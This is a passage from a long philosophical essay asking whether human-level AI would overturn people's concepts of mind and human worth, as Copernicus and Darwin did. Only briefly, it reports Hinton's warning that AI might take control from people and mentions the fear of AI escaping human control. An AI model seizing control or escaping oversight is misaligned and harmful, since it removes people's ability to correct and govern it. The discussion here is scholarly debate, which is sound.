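Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, added machines to the list in 1960. He wrote that with "mechanisms that think and learn", humans were no longer the only species capable of complex, intelligent control of its environment (quoted in Hong 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). He was confident that people would find a new way to describe their place in the universe, but expected it to differ from the old one as much as Copernicus's astronomy differed from Ptolemy's. The programs of the time could do little more than prove simple theorems and play weak chess. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

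Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reinterpreted the list in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1967). He argued that each of the three thinkers had abolished a discontinuity, a term he took from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. Copernicus joined the Earth to the rest of the universe, Darwin joined humans to animals, and Freud joined the conscious mind to the unconscious. The discontinuity between humans and machines remained, and Mazlish expected it to disappear too.

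Mazlish later expanded the essay into a book. *The Fourth Discontinuity*, a 1993 review in Publishers Weekly, describes his claim that people differ from machines only in degree, and his prediction that a new species, "Homo comboticus", would replace the humans who lived before computers. Kirkus Reviews found the book interesting but "finally, unconvincing". Mazlish's version still improves on Freud's in one respect, because it describes a conceptual change that can happen whether or not anyone's pride suffers. Removing a discontinuity means giving up a distinction between kinds, which is one of the deeper changes on Thagard's scale.

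By the 1980s, the comparison was familiar enough to appear in mathematics journals. *Computers and the Nature of Man* (Grabiner, 1986) groups computers with the Copernican and Darwinian revolutions as developments that raise questions about human nature.

In *The Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2014) credits Turing with the fourth revolution, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. He begins with Blaise Pascal, who wrote in the seventeenth century that a human being is only a reed, the feeblest thing in nature, but a reed that thinks. "All our dignity then, consists in thought," Pascal concluded. The first three revolutions did not undermine this claim, because none of them had shown that anything else on Earth could think as well as people do.

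Pascal had built a mechanical calculator to help his father with tax work. Six years after he published a description of it, Thomas Hobbes wrote that reasoning is nothing but reckoning, a kind of adding and subtracting. Together, the machine and the definition imply that a device could reason, and Pascal had based human dignity on that ability. Floridi thinks Turing's work made this plain, and he points to the history of the word "computer". The word used to mean a person who calculates, and the US Civil Service once tested applicants for the job of computer on algebra, spelling and handwriting. After Turing, it came to mean a machine.

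Floridi's claim is about information, not human-level AI as such. He thinks people should see themselves as informational organisms, or "inforgs", who share an environment of information with other agents, some of them artificial. He writes that the artificial ones are "not intelligent like us", though they outsmart people at a growing number of tasks. He called this change a "conceptual revolution" in an earlier article, *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*. In his view, then, the revolution was under way when no machine was close to human level, and it doesn't depend on one. Anyone who cites him as evidence that human-level AI would transform people's worldview is applying his term to a different event.

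Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, call AI a "cognitive decentering", meaning that it displaces humans from the perceived peak of intelligence. They argue that this is true whether or not machines are conscious. People also encounter this change every day in translation programs and writing assistants, whereas the earlier revolutions required them to study a theory.

Cambria and colleagues also argue that machines can have intuition. Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols, so people could still think that only humans had intuition. The paper gives the example of choosing between two absurd claims: that all cats are male and all dogs female, or the reverse. Logic gives no reason to prefer either, but they write that most men in Western culture find it more natural to make the dogs male. Their explanation is that the pattern of brain activity for "dog"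 resembles the one for "man" more than the one for "woman". A neural network also represents meanings as patterns that can be more or less alike, so it can have the same intuition.

Cambria and colleagues claim only that AI performs strongly on tasks under specified conditions, not that it is broadly superior to people. Their main examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go. Skill at particular tasks is rather weak evidence that humans are no longer the most intelligent overall. A human-level machine would be much stronger evidence, so it makes sense to test the argument on that case.

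The argument then has three premises:

1. People take intelligence to give humans a unique place in the world.
2. Human-level AI would show that it does not.
3. Losing such a place has changed people's basic concepts before.

It concludes that human-level AI would probably change them again.

### Whether people's sense of their place depends on intelligence

Like Pascal, Aristotle held that reason distinguishes humans from other animals. In the eighteenth century, Linnaeus named our species *Homo sapiens*, the wise human.

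But many traditions ground human worth in something else. Jews and Christians have taught that God made people in his image and cares for each of them. Buddhists extend moral concern to all beings that can suffer. In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham also argued that moral concern should depend on the ability to suffer, not the ability to reason or talk. Most people today don't think a brilliant physicist is worth more than a slow learner, or that a newborn is worth less than either.

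Medieval Christians believed in creatures more intelligent than themselves. Thomas Aquinas taught that angels grasp at once what people have to work out step by step. He did not conclude that humans were unimportant, because he believed that God had become a man and not an angel.

A defender of the argument can reply that having a unique place is different from having worth. Angels did not compete with people for jobs or outdo them at intellectual work, so a believer could still think of humans as the only reasoning creatures on Earth. Someone who no longer believes in souls also has fewer other grounds for believing in human worth. Immanuel Kant, whose idea of dignity has influenced many secular thinkers, tied it to the capacity for rational moral choice, which an intelligent machine might also have. The first premise is therefore true of only some people, and the argument gives reason to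 expect an upheaval only among them.

Even people in that group may move the boundary between humans and machines. Hong argues that this happened in the 1960s, when computers and automation made intelligence look less special and writers began to treat emotion as the essence of humanity. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski granted that a machine could learn not to repeat an action because it had hit someone, but he thought only a human could decide not to repeat one because it had embarrassed someone. Hong also describes Joey, a severely disturbed boy who believed he was a machine. After years of treatment, Joey joined a holiday parade with a sign saying that feelings were more important than anything under the sun.

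Philosophers had used reason to distinguish people from animals. When people began comparing themselves with computers, they pointed to feelings instead, even though animals plainly have feelings too. Many people apparently believe that humans are special more firmly than they believe any particular reason for it.

If "human" came to mean a feeling creature instead of a reasoning one, that could itself be a conceptual change. But the change in the 1960s was far from complete. According to Hong, military strategists such as Herman Kahn still treated emotion as a danger to clear thinking. And many poets had put feeling first long before computers existed.

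Cambria and colleagues themselves weaken the first premise by concluding that dignity doesn't have to depend on being the most intelligent. They recommend grounding it in self-understanding and ethical responsiveness instead. This seems right, but if so, anyone who realizes this before human-level AI arrives has much less to lose when it does.

### What a machine would add to Darwin

Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Freud, describing the second blow, also wrote that people's mental dispositions, as well as their bodies, show their kinship with animals. Anyone who accepts Darwin's view already regards the human mind as part of nature.

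Not everyone accepted Darwin's view. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, came to believe that it could not explain the higher human faculties. Darwin's view also left humans far more intelligent than any other animal. A crow can bend a wire, but it can't do an engineer's job. A human-level machine could, and it would also show that such intelligence can exist in something that is not alive and has no animal ancestors. The displacement argument gives too little weight to this separation of intelligence from life. Humans' loss of first place would change only a ranking, but the separation could change what people think intelligence is.

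Such a machine also might not humble anyone. Copernicus and Darwin described a natural order that people had not made, but people would have built this machine, and if it resembled today's models, it would have learned largely from human writing. People might reasonably feel prouder after building their intellectual equal. According to Hong, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), suggested in the 1960s that humans became equivalent to God in making a machine that learns. How proud people felt would depend heavily on how well the builders understood the machine, because people take less credit for a result they can't explain.

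Other people will deny that the machine is intelligent. Cambria and colleagues explain this denial as a way of defending wounded pride, and they explain the opposite reaction, in which people imagine AI as a rival that will escape their control, the same way. Freud had similarly explained opposition to psychoanalysis by the injury it did to the ego.

Such explanations are problematic because they fit almost any reaction. One can explain indifference to AI as denial and fear of it as projection, so both seem to confirm that a wound exists. A person's motive for holding a belief is also not evidence of whether the belief is true. Hinton himself has warned publicly since 2023 that AI might take control from people, and calling that warning a defence mechanism would not refute it.

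### What changed after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

The third premise depends on history, and the usual account of Copernicus is doubtful. An UnHerd essay (2026) that treats AI as part of a "Second Copernican Revolution" describes the first as "dislodging man from his former place of honor in the cosmos". But in *The great Copernican cliché* (2001), the literary historian Dennis Danielson denies that the centre of the cosmos was a place of honour.

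In the physics that Europeans inherited from Aristotle, heavy matter falls towards the centre of the universe, so the centre was the bottom, and the unchanging heavens lie above it. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan at its exact centre. In 1610 Galileo argued that the Earth shines with reflected light as the planets do, and said this showed it was not the place where the universe's filth collects. For Galileo, making the Earth a planet raised its status. According to Danielson, the story that Copernicus demoted humanity began with writers of the later seventeenth century, well after Copernicus died in 1543.

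Some readers did feel a loss at the new astronomy, and Danielson's evidence doesn't rule this out. The centre of a universe made for people is a special place, even if it is a lowly one. In 1611 the poet John Donne complained that the "new philosophy calls all in doubt" and that the world had lost "all coherence". But he was complaining that things no longer fitted together, not that humans had come down in rank.

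People also had good physical reasons to resist Copernicus, so injured vanity isn't needed to explain why acceptance took so long. *Copernicus Returns*, an essay that compares his revolution with AI, points out that before anyone understood inertia, people expected a moving Earth to fling everything about. Astronomers also couldn't see the stars shift as they should if the Earth travelled around the Sun, and nobody knew that the stars were far enough away to explain this. Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, stayed popular for about 150 years.

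Freud stood to gain from explaining it that way. His list put psychoanalysis alongside two triumphs of science and cast his critics as people who couldn't bear the truth. Floridi admits that Freud's reading was "rather self-serving" but still finds the line of thought plausible. Because many scientists have serious doubts about psychoanalysis, he lets readers replace it with neuroscience. The list still works with this substitution, but the change suggests that writers choose the entries to fit the pattern. The UnHerd essay adds Marx, for teaching that economic conditions shape people's beliefs.

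A fair list would also include discoveries that displaced humanity but hardly affected its worldview. In 1918 the astronomer Harlow Shapley showed that the Sun is far from the centre of the Milky Way, and within a few years Edwin Hubble had shown that the Milky Way is only one galaxy among many. In purely spatial terms, these discoveries demoted humanity further than Copernicus did, but few people changed their idea of what a human being is.

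Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did all contribute to real changes in concepts, but these were distinct from the supposed losses of rank.

| | Rank that humans supposedly lost | Concept that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | Centre of the universe | "Planet" came to include the Earth and exclude the Sun and Moon |
| Darwin | A separate creation above the animals | Humans became a kind of animal, and classification came to follow descent |
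| Freud | Master of one's own mind | "Mental" no longer meant the same as "conscious" |

Before Copernicus, a planet was a body that wandered among the fixed stars, so the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. Astronomers reclassified all three, and would have had to do so even if everyone had welcomed his theory. Freud complained that people treat "mental" and "conscious" as identical, and psychologists who reject most of his theory now routinely study unconscious mental processes.

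Rank and concepts can therefore change independently. The Earth rose in rank by Galileo's standards, yet the concept of a planet still changed. Shapley's discovery removed humans from another central position but did not change their basic concepts. The third premise is right that these revolutions changed concepts, but it wrongly suggests that lost status caused the change. Most of the change came from new explanations of how planets move and where species come from.

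By itself, the displacement argument gives reason to expect a new ranking and perhaps a lot of distress, but little reason to expect new concepts. Mazlish's version comes closer because it concerns classification, but it would still need a theory of why people and machines belong to the same kind.

### Minds and things

Tobias Rees, a philosopher who works with AI companies, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on human pride. In *Why AI Is a Philosophical Rupture* (2025), an interview with the magazine *Noema*, he argues that for almost four hundred years people in the modern West have understood themselves by distinguishing humans, who think, from machines and other things, which merely work. An intelligent technical system fits neither category, so Rees thinks it breaks the distinction and the concepts built on it.

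The period he has in mind begins with René Descartes, who regarded animals as complicated machines. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes gave two tests for telling a person from a machine built to look human. He argued that the machine could never arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. It might also do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, because reason is a universal instrument while a machine needs a separate mechanism for each task.

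Language models already do well on Descartes's first test, and some people have mistaken GPT-4.5 for a human. A human-level machine would pass the second test by definition. Someone who relied on these tests would then have to accept that the machine has a mind, or find a new way to tell minds from things.

This is a better argument for a conceptual revolution, because the possible outcomes all affect how people classify things, and none requires the machine to outperform anyone. If people decide that the machine has a mind, then some artefacts are minds, and the two are no longer separate kinds. If they decide that it is only a thing, then general intelligence is no longer a sign of a mind, and "intelligent" separates from "minded" much as "mental" separated from "conscious". They might also decide that it is neither, and add a new kind between the two.

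However, scientists had started to break down the division long before Rees described it. As Hong recounts, Wiener saw no essential difference between a person's purposeful movement and that of a torpedo following its target, since feedback explains both. Biologists began to describe heredity in terms of messages and codes. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between a human and a machine. Human-level AI would change little in the worldview of someone who already accepted all this in 1960.

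Rees can answer that most people never stopped distinguishing people from machines, though a few scientists may have blurred the distinction. In ordinary speech a person is a "who" and a machine is a "what", and the law treats people as holders of rights and machines as property. His argument therefore has force as a claim about common sense, even if the science in it is out of date.

But an awkward case doesn't always destroy a distinction. Viruses carry genes and evolve, but they can't reproduce without a host's cells. Biologists still disagree about whether they are alive, yet the concept of a living thing has survived. Similarly, people might call an intelligent machine a very clever tool, which would be easy if they thought it felt nothing. It would be much harder if they came to believe that it could suffer, because they would then have to ask what they owed it. The machine's consciousness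 may therefore matter more to common sense than its level of intelligence.

### Tao's cognitive Copernican revolution

The mathematician Terence Tao also compared AI with Copernicus, in a podcast interview that *Copernicus Returns* quotes. He observed that progress often comes from deleting assumptions instead of adding theories, and he had in mind the assumption that "human intelligence is the center of the universe". He thinks people are now learning that there are very different types of intelligence, with different strengths and weaknesses.

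The essay treats Tao's remark mainly as a lesson in humility, and supports that lesson with the examples of dolphins, forests and the enormous number of stars. That reading repeats the displacement argument. But Tao did not say that humans had dropped to second place, and if intelligence comes in different types, there may be no single way to rank them.

Replacing a single scale of intelligence with several types would be a conceptual change with a close precedent in Darwin's work. Naturalists once arranged living things on a ladder with humans at the top. Darwin replaced the ladder with a branching tree, on which a human and an octopus are two tips and neither is higher. If intelligence were similarly divided into types, "human-level" would roughly describe the abilities of one type, rather than a stage that every intelligent system has to pass.

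Tao's remark is too short to be a worked-out theory, and much of the change it describes is not new. Psychologists already divide human intelligence into many abilities, and biologists have stopped ranking animals by how closely their minds resemble ours. The best new evidence that intelligence comes in very different types is the uneven abilities of current AI. The more evenly a machine's abilities matched ours, the less it would support this view, though a machine that matched people at nearly everything might still reach its answers in strange ways or far exceed us at some tasks.

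## The argument that it would extend what is already understood

On the extension view, a human-level machine would be intelligible in concepts that science and philosophy already have. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Thought is a physical process.
2. The theory of computation explains how a physical process can reason and learn.
3. When people make a natural thing artificially, they usually confirm an existing account of this kind.

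If all three are true, the machine would support a theory of mind that many scientists already accept. It would be one more instance of a thing that thinks, which is the mildest change on Thagard's scale.

### From clockwork to computation

Hobbes, who defined reasoning as reckoning, also believed that only bodies exist and that thoughts are motions inside them. He opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings, and asked why we shouldn't say that a watch has an artificial life. But he couldn't explain how a machine made of such parts would reason.

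In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie drew on evidence from medicine, pointing out that fever, opium and coffee all change how people think. He suggested that an ape might learn to speak if someone taught it as patiently as teachers of the deaf taught their pupils. He also thought a talking machine was no longer impossible, since the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already built a mechanical flute player.

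La Mettrie's cases show that thinking depends on the body, but dualists, who believe that mind and body are separate things, can accept that. An immaterial mind might work badly through a feverish brain, as a good violinist plays badly on a cracked violin. Neurologists have since traced particular abilities to particular parts of the brain, which leaves less for a separate mind to do but does not disprove that one exists.

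Turing supplied the missing mechanism in *On Computable Numbers* (1936). He analysed what a clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper. The clerk looks at a symbol, remembers what stage the calculation has reached, and follows a rule for what to write, where to look next and which stage to enter. A simple machine can do all of that. Turing then proved that a single machine can do the work of any other machine of this type if its tape contains the other machine's rules.

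His proof answered Descartes's claim that a machine needs a separate mechanism for each task, because this universal machine has one mechanism and needs only new instructions for each new task. However, the proof covers only calculation by rules, and it doesn't show that everything a mind does is calculation of this sort.

Some of the best evidence about learning comes from a match between an AI method and the activity of brain cells. AI researchers had already developed a method in which a program predicts how much reward is coming and learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains signal much the same difference. The cells fired when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at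 the signal instead, and their activity dropped if the juice failed to arrive. The theory behind the AI method explained a pattern in brain cells that it had not been designed to explain, which is what one would expect if brains and machines can learn in the same way.

### Dennett's pairing of Darwin with Turing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett connected this history to evolution in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009). In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that Darwin's theory would allow someone to make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett thought MacKenzie had understood the theory very well and was wrong only to find it absurd. Natural selection produced wings although nothing in the process understood aerodynamics.

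Dennett saw the same idea in Turing's work, since a computer can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. He called this "competence without comprehension". He argued that comprehension comes from many small processes, none of which understands anything, and requires nothing else.

If Dennett is right, a human-level machine would be a new example of a principle that biologists and computer scientists already use. But he called that principle a strange inversion because it overturned the older belief that intelligent design requires an intelligent designer. So supporters of the extension view can agree that there is a conceptual revolution about minds, and hold that it began in 1859 with Darwin's *Origin of Species* and that many people have yet to accept it.

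### Urea and the life force

The premise about making natural things artificially depends on historical examples, including a famous one from chemistry. In the early nineteenth century, many chemists thought that living things made their substances with the help of a life force that no laboratory could supply. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler tried to make the salt ammonium cyanate and instead got crystals of urea, a substance found in urine. He wrote to his former teacher, Jöns Jacob Berzelius, that he could make urea without a kidney.

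Textbooks long taught that this experiment refuted the life force, but the historian Douglas McKie called the story "a chemical legend" in 1944. Wöhler himself had seen that a believer could say the life force had survived in the ingredients, because chemists at the time made cyanates from animal material such as horn and blood.

The belief outlasted him in other forms. Louis Pasteur held that only living cells could ferment sugar. Eduard Buchner disproved this in 1897 by fermenting sugar with juice pressed from ground-up yeast. Around the same time, the biologist Hans Driesch revived the idea of a life force to explain why each half of a divided sea urchin embryo can grow into a complete larva.

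The case therefore supports the premise only weakly. Making urea fitted the chemical account of living matter, but that account gained acceptance over decades, as chemists made more substances and biochemists explained more processes. Until then, people who no longer thought a life force was needed to make substances could still use it to explain fermentation, and later the development of embryos. Similarly, someone who believes that thought is not physical could accept that machines can calculate and use language, but still maintain that feeling is not physical.

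The experiment also contributed to a new concept. Ammonium cyanate and urea contain exactly the same atoms in different arrangements:

NH₄OCN → CO(NH₂)₂

Chemists had generally assumed that substances with the same composition were the same substance. With a few counterexamples in mind, Berzelius introduced the term "isomer" in 1830 for substances that have the same composition but different properties. An experiment can thus confirm the general account and still force scientists to add a concept nobody was looking for.

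### Powered flight

Moravec's comparison of AI with flight fits the extension view better. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, nobody had to change their concept of flying. Engineers already assumed that the same mechanics applied to birds and machines. When the performance of their earlier gliders did not match published figures for lift, the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes, which corrected some of the figures without changing the basic concepts.

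However, few educated people in 1900 thought that a special force kept birds in the air, whereas many people now think that minds are not physical. Anything that keeps itself up in the air is also flying, so nobody suspects an aeroplane of merely imitating flight. If intelligence is likewise just a matter of what a system can do, flight is a good comparison. If it requires something inside, such as experience, urea is a closer one, and people will probably go on arguing for decades after the machine works.

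### What philosophers and other people believe

Philosophers are divided about the first premise. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the latest PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered in 2020. About 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. In the first survey, from 2009, the figures were about 56% and 27%, though the two surveys covered different groups of philosophers.

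Supporters of the extension view can reply that they don't need full physicalism, only the weaker premise that a physical process produces everything an intelligent being does. Chalmers can accept that premise. He rejects physicalism because he thinks no physical account explains why experience feels like anything, but he still expects engineers to build human-level AI. The weaker premise is much easier to defend, but it limits the extension view to intelligence and leaves out consciousness, which is still an open question. In the survey, only 3% of the philosophers thought some current AI systems were conscious, but 39% thought some future ones would be.

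Most Americans are not physicalists. In the Pew Research Center's *Religious Landscape Study* of 2023–24, 86% of American adults said that people have a soul or spirit as well as a body. Some of them may think that the soul has nothing to do with solving equations, so a machine that could solve equations wouldn't trouble them. Others think that the soul does the reasoning, and they would have to change a basic belief if a machine could reason.

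This doesn't refute the extension view, which requires only that suitable concepts exist, not that everyone holds them. A person who stopped believing in the soul after working with a human-level AI would have a personal conceptual revolution, but the resulting theory would be one that La Mettrie published in 1747. Human-level AI could therefore transform what the public believes while adding little to science.

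### What a general theory leaves out

A more serious objection is that the theory of computation is too general to explain any particular mind. It applies equally to a chess program, a payroll system and, if the second premise is right, a poet's mind. Turing's proof implies that if thinking is computation, some program can do it, but it doesn't identify the program or explain why one person is witty and another is good at maths.

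Supporters can answer that scientists often have the right general theory long before they can explain a particular case. Physicists had the equations for fluid motion by the 1840s, but for a long time they couldn't explain how insects' small wings produce enough lift. In 1996 Ellington and colleagues studied hawkmoths in smoke, along with a large mechanical model of one, and found that a flapping wing creates a small whirlpool of air along its front edge. This whirlpool provides much of the missing lift, and explaining it required no new physics.

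That is a good reply to anyone who thinks every unexplained mind calls for a revolution, but it works less well against the possibility that minds need concepts of their own. By the 1850s many biologists correctly accepted that animals are made of ordinary atoms, but chemistry had no concept of natural selection, and Darwin still had to invent it. "Minds compute" may likewise be true without supplying the concepts needed to explain minds. The extension view is therefore right only if existing psychology and computer science have the right concepts for describing minds, and physics has the right ones for describing matter.

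In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) reviewed 363 articles to compare human and artificial cognition. They conclude that both rely on statistical processing, association and approximation rather than perfect logic, and that both are prone to bias and distorted memories. They also argue that critics who dismiss language models as mere pattern-matchers often idealise people, who also do a lot of pattern-matching.

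The review offers moderate support at best. Tremblay and colleagues set out to argue that the two are very much alike, and they used a framework that describes all cognition as acquiring, encoding and retrieving information. Two systems will look more alike in such a framework than in one that starts from bodies or feelings. They also acknowledge differences in embodiment, intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things) and conscious experience, which opponents of the extension view usually consider the most important features.

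### AI as normal technology

Two recent positions resemble the extension view because they also deny that AI is unprecedented. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes it as the most influential thing either of them had done.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is usually slowest, because firms, laws and habits have to change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace and people to remain in control of it.

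Critics have attacked both the forecast and the name. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI systems to gradually become able, over the next few decades, to replace people in much of what they do. If so, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word.

The criticism of the name shows how much this position differs from the extension view. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how technology and society affect each other, and they think it is neither accurate nor useful to treat AI as a humanlike intelligence. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could accept everything they write about factories and laws. The extension view is also compatible with expecting human-level machines to put most people out of work within five years, because something well understood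 can still be very disruptive.

### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), group today's models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. They argue that people misclassify the models by thinking of them as intelligent agents.

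Farrell and colleagues mainly compare language models to prices. A buyer of tin doesn't need to know about a flooded mine or a new factory, because the price sums up the effects of both. The summary loses most of the detail, but it is useful, and no single person could have produced it. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing, and can reorganise it on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and think people mistake such systems for agents because they are used to learning from invented characters.

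Shalizi (2025), one of the four, more bluntly calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat in *AI as Social Technology* that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error.

The extension view groups a human-level machine with minds, while Farrell and colleagues group current models with libraries and markets. But this disagreement is only about current models. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day investigate the world and revise its beliefs as people do, since human brains already do this. This is close to the extension view's first premise.

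Farrell and colleagues' classification has become harder to defend since they wrote. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did well on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, where it had to work out rules it could not look up. They could reply that a market also produces prices nobody knew beforehand. But developers now train models on whether they succeed at tasks, as well as on text, so the models are less purely a summary of what people have written. Dependence on culture doesn't distinguish models from people either, because most of what a competent adult can do comes from others. The better evidence for the classification is that people can set themselves new goals and test their beliefs against a changing world. Farrell and colleagues thought in 2025 that all AI systems were very far from doing this.

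### Searle's room

Some people think that human-level AI would not change our understanding of minds because the machine wouldn't have a mind. The best-known argument that it wouldn't have one is the philosopher John Searle's, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as sensible answers. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols, not their meanings.

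Critics often reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics think this begs the question, since the memorised rules might produce understanding he isn't aware of.

The example also relies on an intuition about whether a process understands, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about a process nobody can really picture. A model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, so someone doing one operation a second would take about 11,000 years to write a single piece of a word. Even so, 67% of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey sided with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, while 18% said it does.

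Searle rejected dualism. He thought that brains are machines that cause minds through their biology, so an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think too. But he denied that running a program could supply those powers, and he compared it to simulating a storm on a computer, which doesn't make anything wet. However, a computer that simulates someone doing long division actually divides. Solving problems seems more like division, while pain may be more like the storm. If so, Searle's argument is stronger about feeling than about intelligence.

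### The Catholic Church's position

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two of its departments, reaches a similar conclusion about machines for different reasons. It objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same sense for people and AI. In AI research, the word refers to how well a system performs tasks, while in Christian thought it refers to a capacity of the whole person, which includes the body, relationships, conscience and a search for truth. The note says AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but "not the ability to think", and describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

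Some of the note's reasons concern present technology, such as AI's lack of a body and its current inability to replicate moral discernment. Engineers might at least partly change those facts. Other reasons don't depend on technology. According to the note, people transcend the material world through the soul, although the soul doesn't normally know anything without the body. Human worth comes from being made in God's image, not from skill, so an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone else. On this view, no machine could threaten human dignity, however capable it was.

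The Vatican's later *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), by its International Theological Commission, describes AGI as a future technology that could replace all the computational and operational aspects of human intelligence. The commission asks whether a picture of the human being as a maker and user of technology could ever be complete. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), published in May, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a papal letter with much greater authority than a departmental note. According to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical's main advance over the earlier note is its scope and authority.

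### Opposite reasons for expecting little change

Searle and the Church disagree with supporters of the extension view about both people and machines, though all of them expect existing concepts to survive.

| Position | Is human thought wholly physical? | Would a human-level machine think? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension view | Yes | Yes, in the same sense as people |
| Searle | Yes | Not just by running a program |
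| The Vatican | No | No |
| Farrell and colleagues | They imply that it is | Current models don't, but a future system might |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They take no position | They don't find the comparison useful |

On the extension view, if a machine thinks because it carries out the right physical process, people think for the same reason, and what scientists learn about one should help explain the other. Searle and the Church both deny that a program's success shows what human understanding is.

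Evidence also affects the positions differently. If neuroscientists found that brains and human-level machines solve problems in quite different ways, that would weaken the extension view, or at least its claim that existing theories explain both. The positions of Searle and the Church don't depend on the machine failing any test of performance, which makes them stable but also means that nobody can support them by pointing to things AI does badly.

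Even if the machine has no mind, people could no longer recognise minds by conversation and competence, and neither Searle nor the Church offers a practical alternative. Searle never identified which causal powers of the brain matter, so nobody could check whether a machine has them. The Church can recognise a human being, but it has no test for machine consciousness to offer someone who doesn't share its belief in the soul.

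## Whether a human-level machine could be built without being understood

On the extension view, existing concepts would be enough to understand a human-level machine. Understanding the machine could mean knowing how it was trained, what mechanism the training produced, or why that mechanism amounts to intelligence.

Engineers know exactly how a language model is trained, because they wrote the training method, but it is less clear why the method works so well. In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave image-recognition networks 50,000 pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised all the labels. With correct labels, the same networks learned general patterns that worked on new pictures. The networks' design therefore doesn't explain why they learned general patterns when they could have memorised the labels.

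The mechanism is the way billions of parameters together turn a question into an answer. Nobody writes it, because training searches for parameters that work.

Explaining why a mechanism amounts to intelligence would require identifying which of its features make it intelligent, in terms that also apply to other minds. A complete list of a bird's muscles and feathers describes a mechanism, but explaining why the bird flies requires a theory of lift, which also applies to aeroplanes. AI has no comparable theory. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's cognitive foundations as "conceptually fragmented".

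Producing intelligence clearly doesn't require any of this knowledge. Evolution produced it before anyone existed to understand it, and parents produce it without knowing how a brain works.

### What success by search teaches

Over thousands of years, farmers in Mexico turned a wild grass called teosinte into maize by replanting seeds from the best plants. They learned that selection can change a plant enormously, but nothing about genes. The builders of a human-level machine might learn equally little about intelligence. They would know that some arrangement of parameters produces it and that a search can find that arrangement. Anyone who accepts that brains evolved already knows that a search can produce intelligence, though the builders would also learn that it doesn't require living tissue.

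However, a model is much easier to study than a maize plant or a brain. Researchers can record every number in it, run the same input again, and change a single number to see what happens. Neuroscientists can record at most a few thousand of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain at once, and they can't rerun a person's thoughts with one of them removed.

But having full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard methods from neuroscience on a simulated computer chip that ran old video games. They could observe all 3,510 of its transistors, and engineers already knew how it worked. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some failures stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. A careless researcher might have concluded that these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but they did simple jobs such as helping to add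 numbers. Seeing what fails when a part is disabled can therefore be misleading about what the part does.

### Finding a model's unspoken steps

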